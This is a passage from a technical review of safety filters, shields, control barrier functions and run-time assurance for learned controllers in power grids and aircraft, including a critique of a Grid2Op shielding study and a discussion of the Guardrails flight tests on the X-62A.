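Suppose three generators must supply 100 MW, ignoring losses. The network assigns 40 and 35 MW to the first two, so completion assigns 25 MW to the third. If the third can produce only 20 MW, the violation is 5 MW. Correction moves down the slope of the squared violation. With a step size of 0.1, the first step raises each of the first two generators by 1 MW, which lowers the third to 23 MW. Each step removes 40% of the remaining violation. Supply matches demand exactly throughout, but the third generator's limit is met only approximately, with an excess of about 0.03 MW after ten steps.

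Donti and colleagues developed DC3 for optimisation problems, including the dispatch of a 57-bus grid, but its completion and correction layers can also be placed after a learned policy. When the equations are nonlinear, completion requires an iterative solver that may not converge, and correction may stop at a point that still violates a limit.

| Method | Limits it handles | What it delivers |
|---|---|---|
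| Action masking | Any rule on a finite list of actions | Exact if the mask is correct |
| Closed-form safety layer | Linear limits, at most one binding | Exact nearest action for the model |
| Quadratic programme | Any number of compatible linear limits | Exact nearest action for the model |
| Gauge map | Bounded convex region with a known interior point | Always permitted, though not the nearest action |
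| DC3 | Equalities and inequalities, including nonlinear ones | Equalities to solver precision, inequalities approximately |

Later methods handle a wider range of constraint shapes. RAYEN covers several kinds of convex constraint, and homeomorphic projection covers non-convex regions that can be continuously deformed into a ball. *Improving Feasibility via Fast Autoencoder-Based Projections* (2026) projects with a trained network, which is fast but only approximate.

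### Why power flow resists exact projection

The linear sensitivity in the voltage example is an approximation. Electrical power is the product of voltage and current, so the exact equations contain products of unknowns. For example, a device that draws a constant 1 p.u. of power from a direct-current supply must satisfy V × I = 1. The pairs V = 1.0, I = 1.0 and V = 0.8, I = 1.25 both satisfy this equation, but their midpoint gives 0.9 × 1.125 = 1.0125, so the solutions do not form a convex set. The equations for alternating current, which add sines and cosines of the phase angles, are not convex either. A search for the nearest feasible operating point can therefore return one that is only locally the nearest, and each candidate requires a new iterative calculation.

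Engineers who want a quick projection therefore replace the equations with linear ones. For distribution grids, Su and colleagues describe voltage control with both the full equations and a common simplification called LinDistFlow. For a line with resistance r and reactance x that carries active power P and reactive power Q from bus i to bus j, the simplified equation is

Vⱼ² ≈ Vᵢ² − 2(rP + xQ)

The linear power-flow model LinDistFlow ignores the power lost in the wires. On a grid that branches outwards without loops, this makes the predicted voltages slightly too high. A filter that relies on it is therefore a little too strict at the upper voltage limit and too permissive at the lower one.

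*Curriculum-based Reinforcement Learning for Distribution System Critical Load Restoration* (2022) compares a learned controller with model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises a plan using a model of the grid. The predictive controller planned with linear equations but acted on a nonlinear simulator, and its voltages fell further below the limit and stayed there longer than the learned controller's. The learned controller had trained on the nonlinear simulator and treated voltage only as a soft constraint. A projection layer built on the same linear model would have the same modelling error, so adding one to a good policy could move some actions in the wrong direction.

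Correcting the nonlinear errors step by step takes time. *Test Time Training for AC Power Flow Surrogates* refines a network's predicted power flows with a few gradient steps for each new case. On a 118-bus grid, one network took 0.2 milliseconds without the correction and 15.2 with it. The conventional solver took 23 milliseconds. The correction reduced the errors substantially but did not eliminate them, and it removed most of the network's speed advantage.

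*Physics-informed graph neural network surrogates for real-time transmission–distribution co-optimization* (Nawaz, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) describes another network, which contains a power-flow projection layer. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) summarises the set-up. The network is a *surrogate*, a fast substitute for an optimisation solver. It is not a reinforcement-learning policy, because it learned from between 1,346 and 4,042 solved dispatch problems rather than by trial and error. Generating those solved problems took from 15 minutes to 2.6 hours. The network returns an answer in 0.05 to 0.38 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, more than 4,000 times faster than conventional solvers.

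The largest voltage violation after the projection was 0.0104 p.u. If that is an excess over a limit of 1.05, the voltage reached 1.0604. But Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues also describe the figure as within the permitted band of ±5%, which would make it a deviation rather than a breach, so its practical meaning is unclear. They say the guarantee depends on a fallback to a conventional solver when the projection is not good enough. The same review describes a network that offers "deterministic" guarantees by clamping its voltage outputs to the range from 0.95 to 1.05. Clamping works for a set point that a generator can hold, but at a bus where no equipment controls the voltage, it changes only the predicted value, not the physical voltage.

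### A one-step shield for a transmission grid

A controller with discrete actions can avoid linearisation by running the full power-flow simulation for the one action that the policy proposes. Gitesh Malik tested this in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, published in April 2026. His high-level policy proposes a change to the grid, and a shield simulates the next step. The shield rejects the action if

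max ρₗ(f(s, ã)) > 1

where f is the simulator, s is the current state, and ρₗ is the predicted flow on line l as a fraction of its thermal limit. The maximum runs over all lines.

Malik describes two different responses to a rejected action. In the main text, the shield searches a short list for a safe action that changes as few controls as possible. In the appendix, it does nothing, which can leave an overload in place after an outage, whereas an action from the list would first have to pass the simulation. The appendix also uses a threshold of 0.98 rather than 1 and limits the policy to doing nothing or disconnecting a single line, although the main text mentions reconnections and changes in generation.

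He trained all policies with proximal policy optimisation on Grid2Op's 14-bus grid. The simplest baseline was a "flat" policy, a single network that sends its actions directly to the grid. Other baselines added only the shield or only the hierarchy. Each run lasted at most 200 steps, which is less than 17 hours of grid time if each step was five minutes. Runs in RL2Grid are far longer. The table gives averages per run, and "peak" means the highest loading that any line reached.

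| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Peak loading | Rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses, normal operation | Flat | 164.3 | 0.92 | not reported |
| | Flat with shield | 187.6 | 0.89 | not reported |
| | Random safe actions | 102.1 | 0.96 | not reported |
| 14 buses, forced line outage | Flat | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| | Flat with shield | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| | Hierarchy with shield | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
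| Large grid, no retraining | Flat | 200.0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| | Shield only | 200.0 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| | Hierarchy only | 200.0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| | Hierarchy with shield | 200.0 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

The shield helped most after forced outages, where it tripled the flat policy's survival. But average peak line loading was still 1.14 times the thermal limit, so the shield did not enforce the constraint in this test, even though Malik calls safety a "runtime invariant". A shield can reject actions that would overload a line, but it cannot prevent outages, which can also overload lines.

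The full controller survived every outage run, and the shield rejected an average of one action in 800 steps. Because the shield intervened so rarely, the survival was probably due mostly to the hierarchical policy. Malik reports no outage test of the hierarchy alone, which would show whether this is true, and no test of a controller that always does nothing. The lack of a do-nothing test is a serious omission if the policy could only disconnect lines or do nothing, because a policy that had learned to do almost nothing would also cause few rejections.

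With only those two options, every disconnection would also be permanent. A one-step check might approve each disconnection on its own while the grid became steadily weaker. This could explain why random safe actions kept the 14-bus grid running for only about half of a normal run, even though the average peak loading was below the limit.

Malik also ran the 14-bus controller on other grids without retraining. On one that he does not identify, it survived for 190.2 steps on average over 20 runs, with a peak loading of 0.84 and 0.1 rejections per run. On the large grid it survived all 200 steps, but so did every baseline, and the flat policy without a shield had almost the same peak loading. The large-grid test therefore gives no evidence for Malik's conclusion that the hierarchy and the shield made the transfer possible. He gives the size of this grid as 118 buses in one place and 59 lines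 in another, but 59 lines cannot connect 118 buses. He also does not explain how a neural network with a fixed number of inputs and outputs, trained on 14 buses, could control a larger grid.

The shield made its predictions with the simulator's own model of the grid, so none of these tests measured the effect of an inaccurate model. Malik acknowledges that a real grid would need a fast and reliable substitute for the simulator, and that overloads that develop over several steps require predicting further ahead.

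### Filtering during training or only at deployment

A designer can train a policy without a filter and add one afterwards, so the policy learns from its own mistakes in the simulator. But after deployment, the filter changes some commands, and they no longer have the effect that the policy learned to expect. For example, the policy may rely on injecting 2 MVAr now and withdrawing it later. If a projection cuts the injection to 1 MVAr, the later withdrawal may be wrong. The nearest safe action can also be a poor one, because distance from the proposed action does not measure cost or usefulness.

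Training with the filter in place removes this mismatch and prevents many violations during exploration. The filter becomes part of the system the policy controls. In the voltage example, proposals of 2, 5 and 10 MVAr all result in an injection of 1 MVAr and the same reward, so training does not favour the smallest, and the proposals can drift further beyond the limit. If the filter then fails, a proposal of 10 MVAr would raise the voltage to 1.23 p.u. The policy can therefore come to depend completely on its filter, even if no violations occur in training.

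Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues report a similar problem in a study of energy storage. A low-level controller adjusted every command to fit the storage limits, which enforced the constraints but gave the learning algorithm too little feedback. The researchers therefore added penalties to the reward.

The training program must also distinguish the proposed action from the executed one. Proximal policy optimisation adjusts the probability of the action that the policy chose, so the program has to record the proposal. If it records the executed action instead, the policy gets credit for the filter's choice. Algorithms that learn the value of each action receive results only for executed actions, so their estimates for proposals beyond the limit are guesses. A policy trained on those guesses may learn to make worse proposals.

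If the program can calculate how the executed action changes with the proposal, it can pass the training signal back through the filter. For a projection with one binding limit, the derivative is

∂a/∂ã = I − ggᵀ/(gᵀg)

where I is the identity matrix and g is the vector of sensitivities. This removes the part of the signal that points across the limit and keeps the part that runs along it. With a single inverter nothing is left, since changing the proposal from 2 to 2.1 MVAr leaves the injection at 1. With two inverters whose sensitivities at the limiting bus are 0.02 and 0.01, raising the second proposal by 1 MVAr raises the second injection by 0.8 and lowers the first by 0.4. The predicted voltage stays the same, and the policy can still learn how to divide the work between the inverters. A gauge map avoids the loss of signal, because different outputs of the network always lead to different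 actions.

*Refining Graphical Neural Network Predictions Using Flow Matching for Optimal Power Flow* (2025) trains its power dispatch network with a soft projection that lets the training signal through, then deploys it with an iterative version that enforces the limits exactly. The network's output layer therefore differs slightly between training and deployment.

Another option is to subtract β‖a − ã‖² from the reward, which penalises every correction. In the voltage example, if the policy proposes 2 MVAr, this pushes it towards 1 MVAr, where the penalty is zero. The filter enforces the limit whatever the value of β, so a poor choice of β does less harm than a poor choice of weight on violations. Shi, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Safety Layer*, used a correction penalty of this kind for voltage control by several policies, each acting on local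 measurements. They report that their safety layer corrected unsafe actions in a simulated distribution grid and also improved the policies.

A policy trained with masking also depends on the mask. The score of a masked action does not affect the outcome, so training never lowers it in that situation, and the action may regain a high probability if someone removes the mask.

How often a filter intervenes gives a first indication of how much the policy relies on it. Malik interprets frequent rejections as a sign that the policy has not learned the constraints. In his outage test, the shield rejected about 15% of the flat policy's actions. Switching the filter off in a simulator tests this reliance more directly. On Malik's large grid, the hierarchical policy survived just as long without the shield, but its average peak loading rose from 0.87 to 0.98, which left almost no margin for an error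 in the model.

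## Safe sets, shields and backup manoeuvres

An aircraft 100 metres above its altitude floor and descending at 100 metres per second has not yet broken any limit. But it needs about 127 metres to pull out at a net 4 g, as calculated earlier, so it will cross the floor whatever the controller does. A filter that checks only whether the next state is above the floor detects no violation.

Let z be the height above the floor, w the descent rate and a the largest net upward acceleration available. Ignoring the time that the acceleration takes to build up, stopping the descent uses w²/(2a) metres of height. A controller can therefore save the aircraft only if

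z ≥ w²/(2a)

The states that satisfy this inequality form a *control invariant set*. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines a set as *forward invariant* under a particular controller if every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it forever. A set is control invariant if at least one permitted controller makes it forward invariant. The set of all states above the floor is not control invariant, because it includes the dive that will cross the floor whatever the controller does.

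The filter failed because it checked the wrong set. Looking one step ahead would have been enough if the filter had accepted only actions that keep the next state inside the control invariant set, because a safe action would then exist at every later step. The set does not have to be the largest possible, but a smaller set makes the filter intervene earlier.

Such a set is hard to find. The general method solves an equation over every combination of the state variables. With 100 values for each variable, three variables give a million combinations, and the eight in the simplified F-16 model that Singletary and colleagues used give 10¹⁶. Practical methods therefore either simplify the system until the calculation is possible or find a smaller set that is easier to compute.

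### Shields computed from a discrete model

*Model checking* is an automated search through the states of a finite model. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to compute a shield in this way. The algorithm works backwards from the violations:

1. Mark every state that breaks a limit.
2. Mark every state from which each available action leads, or could lead, to a marked state.
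3. Repeat step 2 until it adds no new states.

Suppose height and descent rate are whole numbers. At each step the controller can change the descent rate by at most one unit, and the aircraft then loses height equal to the new rate. At height 0 with a descent rate of 2, even the best action, reducing the rate to 1, takes the aircraft below the floor, so the first round marks this state. At height 2 with a descent rate of 3, the best action leads to the state already marked, so the second round marks this state too. A one-step check against the floor would have accepted it because height 0 is not below the floor. The states still unmarked at the end form a control invariant set, and the shield allows only actions that stay inside it.

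In step 2, "could lead" includes events that the controller does not choose. Könighofer and colleagues treat the environment as an opponent in a game. In their example, a delivery drone next to a building is in danger even if it flies parallel to the wall, because the wind may push it diagonally into the building. The resulting guarantee holds for every sequence of disturbances in the model, which is the strictest kind of constraint described earlier. The method can also be very cautious because it gives an improbable gust the same weight as a likely one.

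A shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. A *pre-shield* gives the policy a list of safe actions, which works like a mask. A *post-shield* checks the chosen action and replaces it if necessary. A post-shield is easier to add to an existing algorithm, but it can slow exploration and make it less clear which action led to a reward. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the replacement action. As noted earlier, this method does not suit proximal policy optimisation.

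When no action is safe in every case, the designer can use a *probabilistic shield*, which allows an action if the probability of a violation within the next h steps is at most ε, assuming the safest possible behaviour afterwards. The horizon has to be finite because even a very rare failure becomes almost certain over unlimited time.

This rule can let the total risk exceed the threshold. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four decisions, a threshold of 10%, and an action that carries a 10% risk each time. The shield allows the action at every step because the policy could behave safely from then on. A policy that takes it all four times fails with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Könighofer and colleagues accept this because tracking past risks is harder to compute and forbids actions because of dangers that have already passed.

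They tested both kinds of shield on small grid worlds. In the first, a drone had to deliver packages while a second drone tried to collide with it. The shielded policy never crashed, even in training, and learned the task much faster than the unshielded one because avoiding the other drone was the hardest part. In the second, gusts had a 5% chance of displacing the drone at each step. Shields that tolerated a 3% or 5% risk over 20 steps led to faster learning and higher rewards than either no shield or a zero-risk shield, which forced the drone to fly all the way round a building.

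A shield's guarantee depends on its model. If the model wrongly labels a state as safe, the shield will let the policy enter it. The model must also be small enough to search. Könighofer and colleagues cite methods that handle billions of states, partly by leaving out features that do not affect safety. A shield cannot ensure that a camera recognises an obstacle. If the system leaves the safe set, it needs a fallback action such as braking or landing.

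Running a shield can also take a lot of computing time. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained policies to navigate a simple two-dimensional world. A shield eliminated collisions for the five best policies, which had collided at rates of 0.2% to 0.6% without it. It overrode only 5% to 11% of actions but had to check all of them, with a run-time overhead of 31 to 40 times. Whether that matters depends on the absolute time, because a small network may take only microseconds. To reduce the overhead, they prove in advance that the policy is safe for some regions of its inputs and run the shield only in the others.

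### Control barrier functions

Aircraft move continuously, and dividing their states into cells loses precision. A *control barrier function* avoids this by describing the safe set with a formula. It is a function h of the state x that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. The method assumes that the control input u enters the equations of motion linearly:

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

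The controller must then choose u so that

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. This inequality lets h fall, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it, so h can approach zero and never cross it. Take a drone that can set its vertical speed directly, with h equal to its height above the floor and α = 0.1 per second. It may descend at up to 50 metres per second at a height of 500 metres and at up to 10 at a height of 100. At the floor it may not descend at all.

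A filter built on this inequality changes the proposed command u_d as little as possible:

minimise ‖u − u_d‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

Because dh/dt is linear in u, this is a quadratic programme with one linear constraint. The nearest-action formula used in the safety layer solves it without an optimisation solver. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) derive such filters for aircraft in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*.

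A pilot or policy controls acceleration, however, not vertical speed. Height alone then fails as a barrier function, because its rate of change does not depend on the current command. The usual remedy is an *extended* barrier that includes speed:

h = γz − w

Keeping this h at or above zero limits the descent rate w to γ times the height z. To stay on the edge of this set as the height falls, the aircraft needs an upward acceleration of γw. With γ = 0.1 per second, an aircraft descending at 200 metres per second must start to level out at 2,000 metres, with an acceleration of 20 m/s², or about 2 g. With γ = 0.5, it may keep diving until it is 400 metres above the floor, but staying in the set then requires about 10 g. An aircraft limited to 4 g needs 510 metres to level out, so it crosses the floor.

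The set with γ = 0.5 is therefore not control invariant for the real aircraft, although the proof is valid for an aircraft with unlimited acceleration. Molnar and colleagues' guarantee has the same gap. They point out that capping the commands, or relaxing the barrier when it conflicts with the cap, removes the formal guarantee. They instead tuned the parameters until the commands looked reasonable in simulation.

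In their geofence example, a valid formula also produces an impossible command. An extended barrier based on position and velocity depends on how fast the aircraft is moving towards the fence, but not on its roll angle. The filter could therefore change speed and pitch but never roll the aircraft into a turn, and it commanded a fixed-wing aircraft to stop in front of the fence. Molnar and colleagues corrected this with *backstepping*. They calculated a safe turn rate, then subtracted a penalty from h for any difference between that rate and the actual one. The filter could then reduce the penalty by rolling the aircraft, which in simulation avoided another aircraft and turned away from two geofence boundaries.

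The other aircraft and the two boundaries gave three separate barriers, which the researchers merged into one using a smooth approximation of their minimum. The merged function may not be a valid barrier, since one limit may require a left turn and another a right turn. Molnar and colleagues describe the general conditions for validity as an open problem. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) lists two related problems for learned controllers. The quadratic programme may have no solution, and the filter may cause deadlock, in which the system stays safe but stops making progress.

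### Backup controllers and run-time assurance

A system with a trusted way to escape danger does not need a formula for the whole safe set. In run-time assurance, a monitor checks an untrusted controller and switches to a simple backup controller when it predicts a violation of the safety constraints. The untrusted controller can be a neural network or a person.

Automatic ground collision avoidance on military jets uses a backup manoeuvre. Singletary and colleagues call collisions with the ground the leading cause of F-16 fatalities, and high g-forces can disorient pilots or make them lose consciousness. The system compares the predicted flight path with the terrain and, if it predicts a collision, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

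This arrangement works only if the monitor switches while the backup can still succeed, and if the backup works from every state in which a switch can happen. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) makes these assumptions explicit in a simulation study. Its policies balance pendulums and hovering quadrotors, choosing both a command and how long to hold it. Before each command, a monitor uses a linear model to predict a critical quantity, such as the tilt angle. If the prediction exceeds a threshold, a standard linear controller takes over for the shortest interval. The threshold is below the angle at which this controller would reach its maximum force, with a margin of 1.9 degrees on the pendulum.

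The researchers also checked that the backup moves the system towards rest. They measured the distance from rest by an energy-like quantity, xᵀPx, where P is a fixed matrix. If M is the matrix that gives the next state under the backup, this quantity never grows as long as

P − MᵀPM

has no negative eigenvalues. The condition held for a pendulum, a cart with a pole and a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. It applies only near the balance point, to the linear model, and while the backup stays below its maximum force.

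The condition did not hold for a quadrotor with 12 state variables, but the researchers kept this case to test the method without its certificate. A trained policy held its commands for 0.3 seconds on average, close to the maximum allowed, and the monitor never intervened. This is evidence that the policy was good, but it provides little evidence about the backup, which was never used. On the simpler systems, a policy trained by a Lagrangian method under the same limit had violation rates of up to 35%.

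A backup controller can also define a safe set. Instead of calculating the set in advance, the monitor simulates the backup from the current state and checks whether it would succeed. In Guardrails, the system that Singletary and colleagues developed, the calculation is

h_I(x) = min{ smallest h over the next T seconds, h_b after T seconds }

Here h measures the distance to the limits, as before, and h_b is zero or positive if the manoeuvre has ended in a known safe condition. Both are evaluated along the simulated path. The states with h_I ≥ 0 form the *implicit safe set*, so called because no one writes it down explicitly. This set is control invariant, because the backup can finish its manoeuvre from any state in it and then stay in the safe condition.

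This excludes some of the largest possible safe set. If the backup for the diving aircraft pulled up at a net 2 g instead of 4, the simulation would require 255 metres instead of 127. But each decision takes only one short simulation, and the computation grows far more slowly with the number of state variables than it would in a search through every combination of their values. The simulation also includes the limits on the controls, which the simple barrier functions left out.

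### Guardrails on the X-62A

The X-62A is an F-16 that Lockheed Martin modified to test flight software. Between 9 and 20 September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on it with the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base. They believe these were the first tests of a method based on control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

Their backup was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. At speed V and roll angle φ, the turn's radius is V²/(g tan φ) and the load factor, which is the force on the pilot as a multiple of normal weight, is 1/cos φ. At 200 metres per second and a roll angle of 60 degrees, the radius is about 2.4 kilometres and the load factor is 2. An aircraft flying straight at a geofence must therefore begin the turn at least 2.4 kilometres away, plus the distance it covers while rolling. The aircraft finishes the turn flying away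 from the fence, which keeps it safe indefinitely if the fence is a single straight line. In a closed area it would eventually reach the opposite side, so the backup would have to end differently, perhaps in a continuous circle.

Guardrails did not switch abruptly between pilot and backup. It mixed their commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

λ = exp(−β max(0, h_I))

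The constant β sets how early the backup gains influence. The backup's weight, λ, is 5% when βh_I is 3 and 37% when it is 1. At the edge of the safe set λ is 1 and the pilot has no influence. Singletary and colleagues prove that this rule keeps the modelled aircraft inside the implicit safe set, whoever gives the other command. The proof assumes that this command varies continuously with the state, which would not be true of a policy that chooses from a short list of actions. The mixing rule needs no optimisation. A conventional barrier filter would have to calculate how h_I changes with each state variable, which takes a lot of computation when h_I comes from a simulation.

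A human pilot flew all the tests and deliberately tried to break the limits. The researchers report success on all 14 test points over five flights. The table describes the results that were published in detail.

| Limits | What the pilot did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor from 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | Commands stayed within the limits, but the measured load exceeded them slightly |
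| Altitude from 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Pushed against the ceiling, then the floor | Both limits held, with mild oscillation near the floor |
| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll across it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned and flew parallel to the fence |
| Geofence and altitude floor | Approached both at once with the nose about 5 degrees down | The aircraft rolled to about 60 degrees and pulled up; the pilot later took over and ended the test |
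| Geofence, altitude and load factor | Attacked the limits repeatedly, in one test for 10 minutes | Position and altitude limits held, and the measured load again exceeded its limit slightly |

The pilot kept partial control throughout the altitude test because λ never reached 1. In one of the combined tests, Guardrails rolled the aircraft to 75 degrees to keep it parallel to the fence. A level turn at that angle has a load factor of 3.9, just below the limit of 4.

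The load-factor limit was not a hard constraint by the definition used here, because the measured load exceeded it by fractions of a g. Guardrails enforced the limit by capping the commanded load. The model assumed that the aircraft approaches a commanded load smoothly and never overshoots. The real control system is more complicated, so the proof, though correct for the model, did not hold for the aircraft. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a safety margin or using a better model.

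The model also treated the aircraft as a point, set the angle of attack to zero and ignored wind. In the turn described above, the aircraft takes about 18 seconds to become parallel to the fence, so a steady wind of 20 metres per second towards the fence would carry it 370 metres further than the simulation predicts. Repeating the simulation from each new position corrects some of this error, and early mixing leaves some margin, but the proof does not account for wind or any other disturbance. Singletary and colleagues argue that similar methods with even simpler models have worked on robots. That makes the approach plausible but does not show how large a margin an F-16 needs.

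Singletary and colleagues also found Guardrails too cautious near the altitude floor, where it began to intervene relatively far from the limit. The oscillation there occurred because λ rose and fell as the pilot and the backup pushed in opposite directions. A sharper mixing rule or a more aggressive backup would reduce it, but the researchers wanted the pilot to keep some authority. The aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests, so they propose adding limits on pitch and angle of attack. They also leave avoiding other aircraft for future work.

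Fourteen successes are too few to establish a low failure rate. Even if the test points had been a random sample of flight conditions, they would show only that the failure rate is below about 19%, at 95% confidence. The tests are better evidence that a jet can run the method in flight and that a crude model can be accurate enough for limits on position and altitude.

They also leave open how Guardrails would work with a learned policy. A pilot trying to break the limits is a demanding test, and the proof does not depend on who is flying. But a policy can change its commands many times a second, which might excite fast motions that the model omits. A policy trained with the filter might also learn to fly constantly at the limits.

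The flight tests involved no learned policy, but in simulation Molnar and colleagues let a barrier filter override a controller trained by reinforcement learning. The controller was a neural network trained to hold a given altitude, heading and speed. The simulated aircraft was a detailed model of the X-62A, built from flight-test data, while the filter used a much simpler model with seven state variables. In the one scenario they report, the aircraft was heading towards another, and the filter altered the network's commands enough to avoid a collision. The simulator would have stopped if the aircraft had exceeded any of several other limits, such as its angle of attack. The researchers kept the aircraft within these limits by tuning the filter through trial and error, without a proof that the limits would hold.

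### Shields that adapt to an uncertain model

A designer who does not know a parameter exactly can assume the worst value. Suppose a train's brakes decelerate it at between 0.5 and 1 m/s². Stopping from 30 m/s takes 900 metres in the worst case and 450 in the best, so a fixed shield has to brake 900 metres before the stopping point. If measurements show that the deceleration is at least 0.8 m/s², the shield can safely reduce this distance to 563 metres.

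*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents shields that relax in this way. An engineer writes the safety rule with bounds in place of exact parameters, then uses a theorem prover to prove once, before operation, that the rule is safe whenever the bounds are correct. While the system runs, a separate program tightens the bounds from noisy measurements, which makes the shield more permissive.

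Any bound calculated from noisy data may be wrong, so the designer sets a total risk budget, ε, and each new bound uses part of it. Once the budget is used up, the bounds stay fixed. This keeps the whole run safe with probability at least 1 − ε, which is a chance constraint rather than a hard one, although ε can be very small. The policy may choose which measurements to combine, but only before their values are available. Otherwise it could select readings that happen to justify a bolder action.

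The method had no crashes in four simulated case studies. In one, an aircraft had to avoid an intruder that either followed the standard avoidance rules or behaved as an adversary. The table gives averages for that case.

| Policy | Score after training | Crashes in training | Crashes in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 6.7 | 987 | 25 |
| Fixed shield | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Adaptive shield | 6.6 | 0 | 0 |

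The adaptive shield recovered nearly all the performance lost with the fixed one, because the policy could avoid drastic manoeuvres once it had identified the intruder as cooperative. The shields increased the computing time for training by at most 15%. The risk budget in this case was one in ten million per run, or one in a thousand over 10,000 runs.

The guarantee still relies on the engineer's assumptions about how the unknown quantity enters the equations and how the measurement noise behaves. If a sensor has a constant error that the noise model leaves out, the program may tighten a bound past the true value, and the shield will then permit unsafe actions. Writing the proofs also takes skill. Of the 32 proof tasks in the four cases, the theorem prover completed 27 automatically or with trivial help, and Feng and colleagues estimate that an experienced user could finish each of the other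 five in under an hour.

### Why safe sets are hard to compute for a large grid

A large grid has too many possible configurations to search exhaustively. If 100 lines can each be in or out of service, they have about 10³⁰ configurations, even without counting the states of loads and generators. Könighofer and colleagues reduce the size of a model by leaving out features irrelevant to safety, but a grid has few such features, because power redistributes over the whole network when any line fails. A large grid also has many state variables, and its controller can observe the system only in part. Kushwaha and Biron regard these two properties as the main obstacle to wider use of barrier and Lyapunov methods.

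Barrier functions are also difficult to use on power grids because the power-flow equations are nonlinear and change abruptly when a line is switched. A function that is valid for one grid layout may therefore be invalid for the next. Many limits apply at once, and a single barrier function that combines them would have to be valid for all of them.

The N-1 criterion can be seen as a limited version of the safety game in which the opponent has one move, the loss of a listed component, and the grid must stay within its limits afterwards. Control invariance is stricter because, after each loss, the grid must also return to a state in which it can withstand another. The one-step shield Malik tested is weaker than both, since it checks only the predicted line flows after the proposed action.

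Researchers have computed invariant sets only for small grid models. Tabas and Zhang's frequency controller, described earlier, used one for a modified 9-bus grid. They could compute it because they assumed linear frequency dynamics and bounded disturbances, and used a set with flat sides. The number of sides in such a set can grow very quickly with the number of state variables, so the same calculation may not be practical for a grid with hundreds of buses.

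Simulating a backup scales better. A monitor could check each proposed action by simulating an hour of a trusted backup plan after each of 200 contingencies. With five-minute steps, this takes 2,400 power-flow calculations per action. At 23 milliseconds each, the time reported for a 118-bus grid, they would take about 55 seconds, which fits between two decisions in Grid2Op. This would be much harder for frequency control, where the monitor has to simulate fast dynamics and has only seconds to act.

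The engineer would still have to choose a suitable backup. An aircraft can usually return to level flight and stay there for a long time. A grid has no equivalent resting state, because demand, wind and sunshine keep changing, and an operating point that is safe at noon may overload a line by evening. Disconnecting customers is often an effective backup, but it is one of the outcomes operators want to prevent, so a guarantee based on it could protect the equipment without protecting the supply to customers.

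## Policies that are stable by construction

For some control problems, a designer can restrict the form of the neural network so that every setting of its weights gives a stable system, instead of using a filter or shield to correct the network's actions. *Stable* here means that the system returns to a resting state, called an equilibrium, after a disturbance. Training then searches only among stable policies, and the controller needs no stability monitor while it runs. Most of this work concerns frequency and voltage on power grids.

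### A proof for one generator

The standard tool is a *Lyapunov function*, a function V of the state that is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, and that decreases along every path the system can take. One example is xᵀPx, which Haroon and colleagues used to check their backup controller.

Suppose the whole grid behaves like one large rotating generator:

M dw/dt = p − Dw − u(w)

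Here w is the deviation of the frequency from its nominal value, M is the inertia, and p is generation minus demand. The term Dw, with D positive, is the natural response of generators and loads, which opposes the deviation. The learned controller withdraws the power u(w), or injects power if u(w) is negative. At an equilibrium w*, p = Dw* + u(w*). If u increases with w, so does Dw + u(w), and there can be only one such point. Take

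V = M(w − w*)²/2

Its rate of change is

dV/dt = (w − w*)(p − Dw − u(w)) = −D(w − w*)² − (w − w*)(u(w) − u(w*))

The first term is negative unless w = w*. In the second, the two brackets have the same sign because u is increasing, so subtracting their product cannot raise V. V therefore falls until the frequency settles at w*. The proof uses no numerical value of M, D or p, so it still holds if the engineer's estimates of them are wrong.

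An unrestricted network has no such protection. If D = 1 and the network has learned u(w) = −2w over some range, the equation in that range becomes M dw/dt = p + w, so the deviation grows faster as it gets larger.

### Networks that can only increase

Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, built this condition into a small neural network. For positive deviations its output is

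f(w) = q₁ max(w, 0) + q₂ max(w − c₂, 0) + q₃ max(w − c₃, 0) + …

where the thresholds c₂, c₃ and so on are positive and rise in order. Each term switches on at its threshold, so the slope of f is the running total of the weights q. Weights of 3, −2 and 4 give slopes of 3, 1 and 5. The training program adjusts the slopes, keeps each at zero or above, and calculates the weights from them. No training step can therefore produce a decreasing function. A mirror image of the formula handles negative deviations, and a cap keeps the output within the power rating of the device. The cap can flatten the function but cannot make it fall.

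Cui and colleagues also prove that such networks can approximate any bounded, reasonably smooth increasing function through the origin to any desired accuracy. The restriction therefore rules out only controllers that sometimes respond less to a larger deviation. Some of those would also be stable, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary for stability.

### Frequency control on a 39-bus grid

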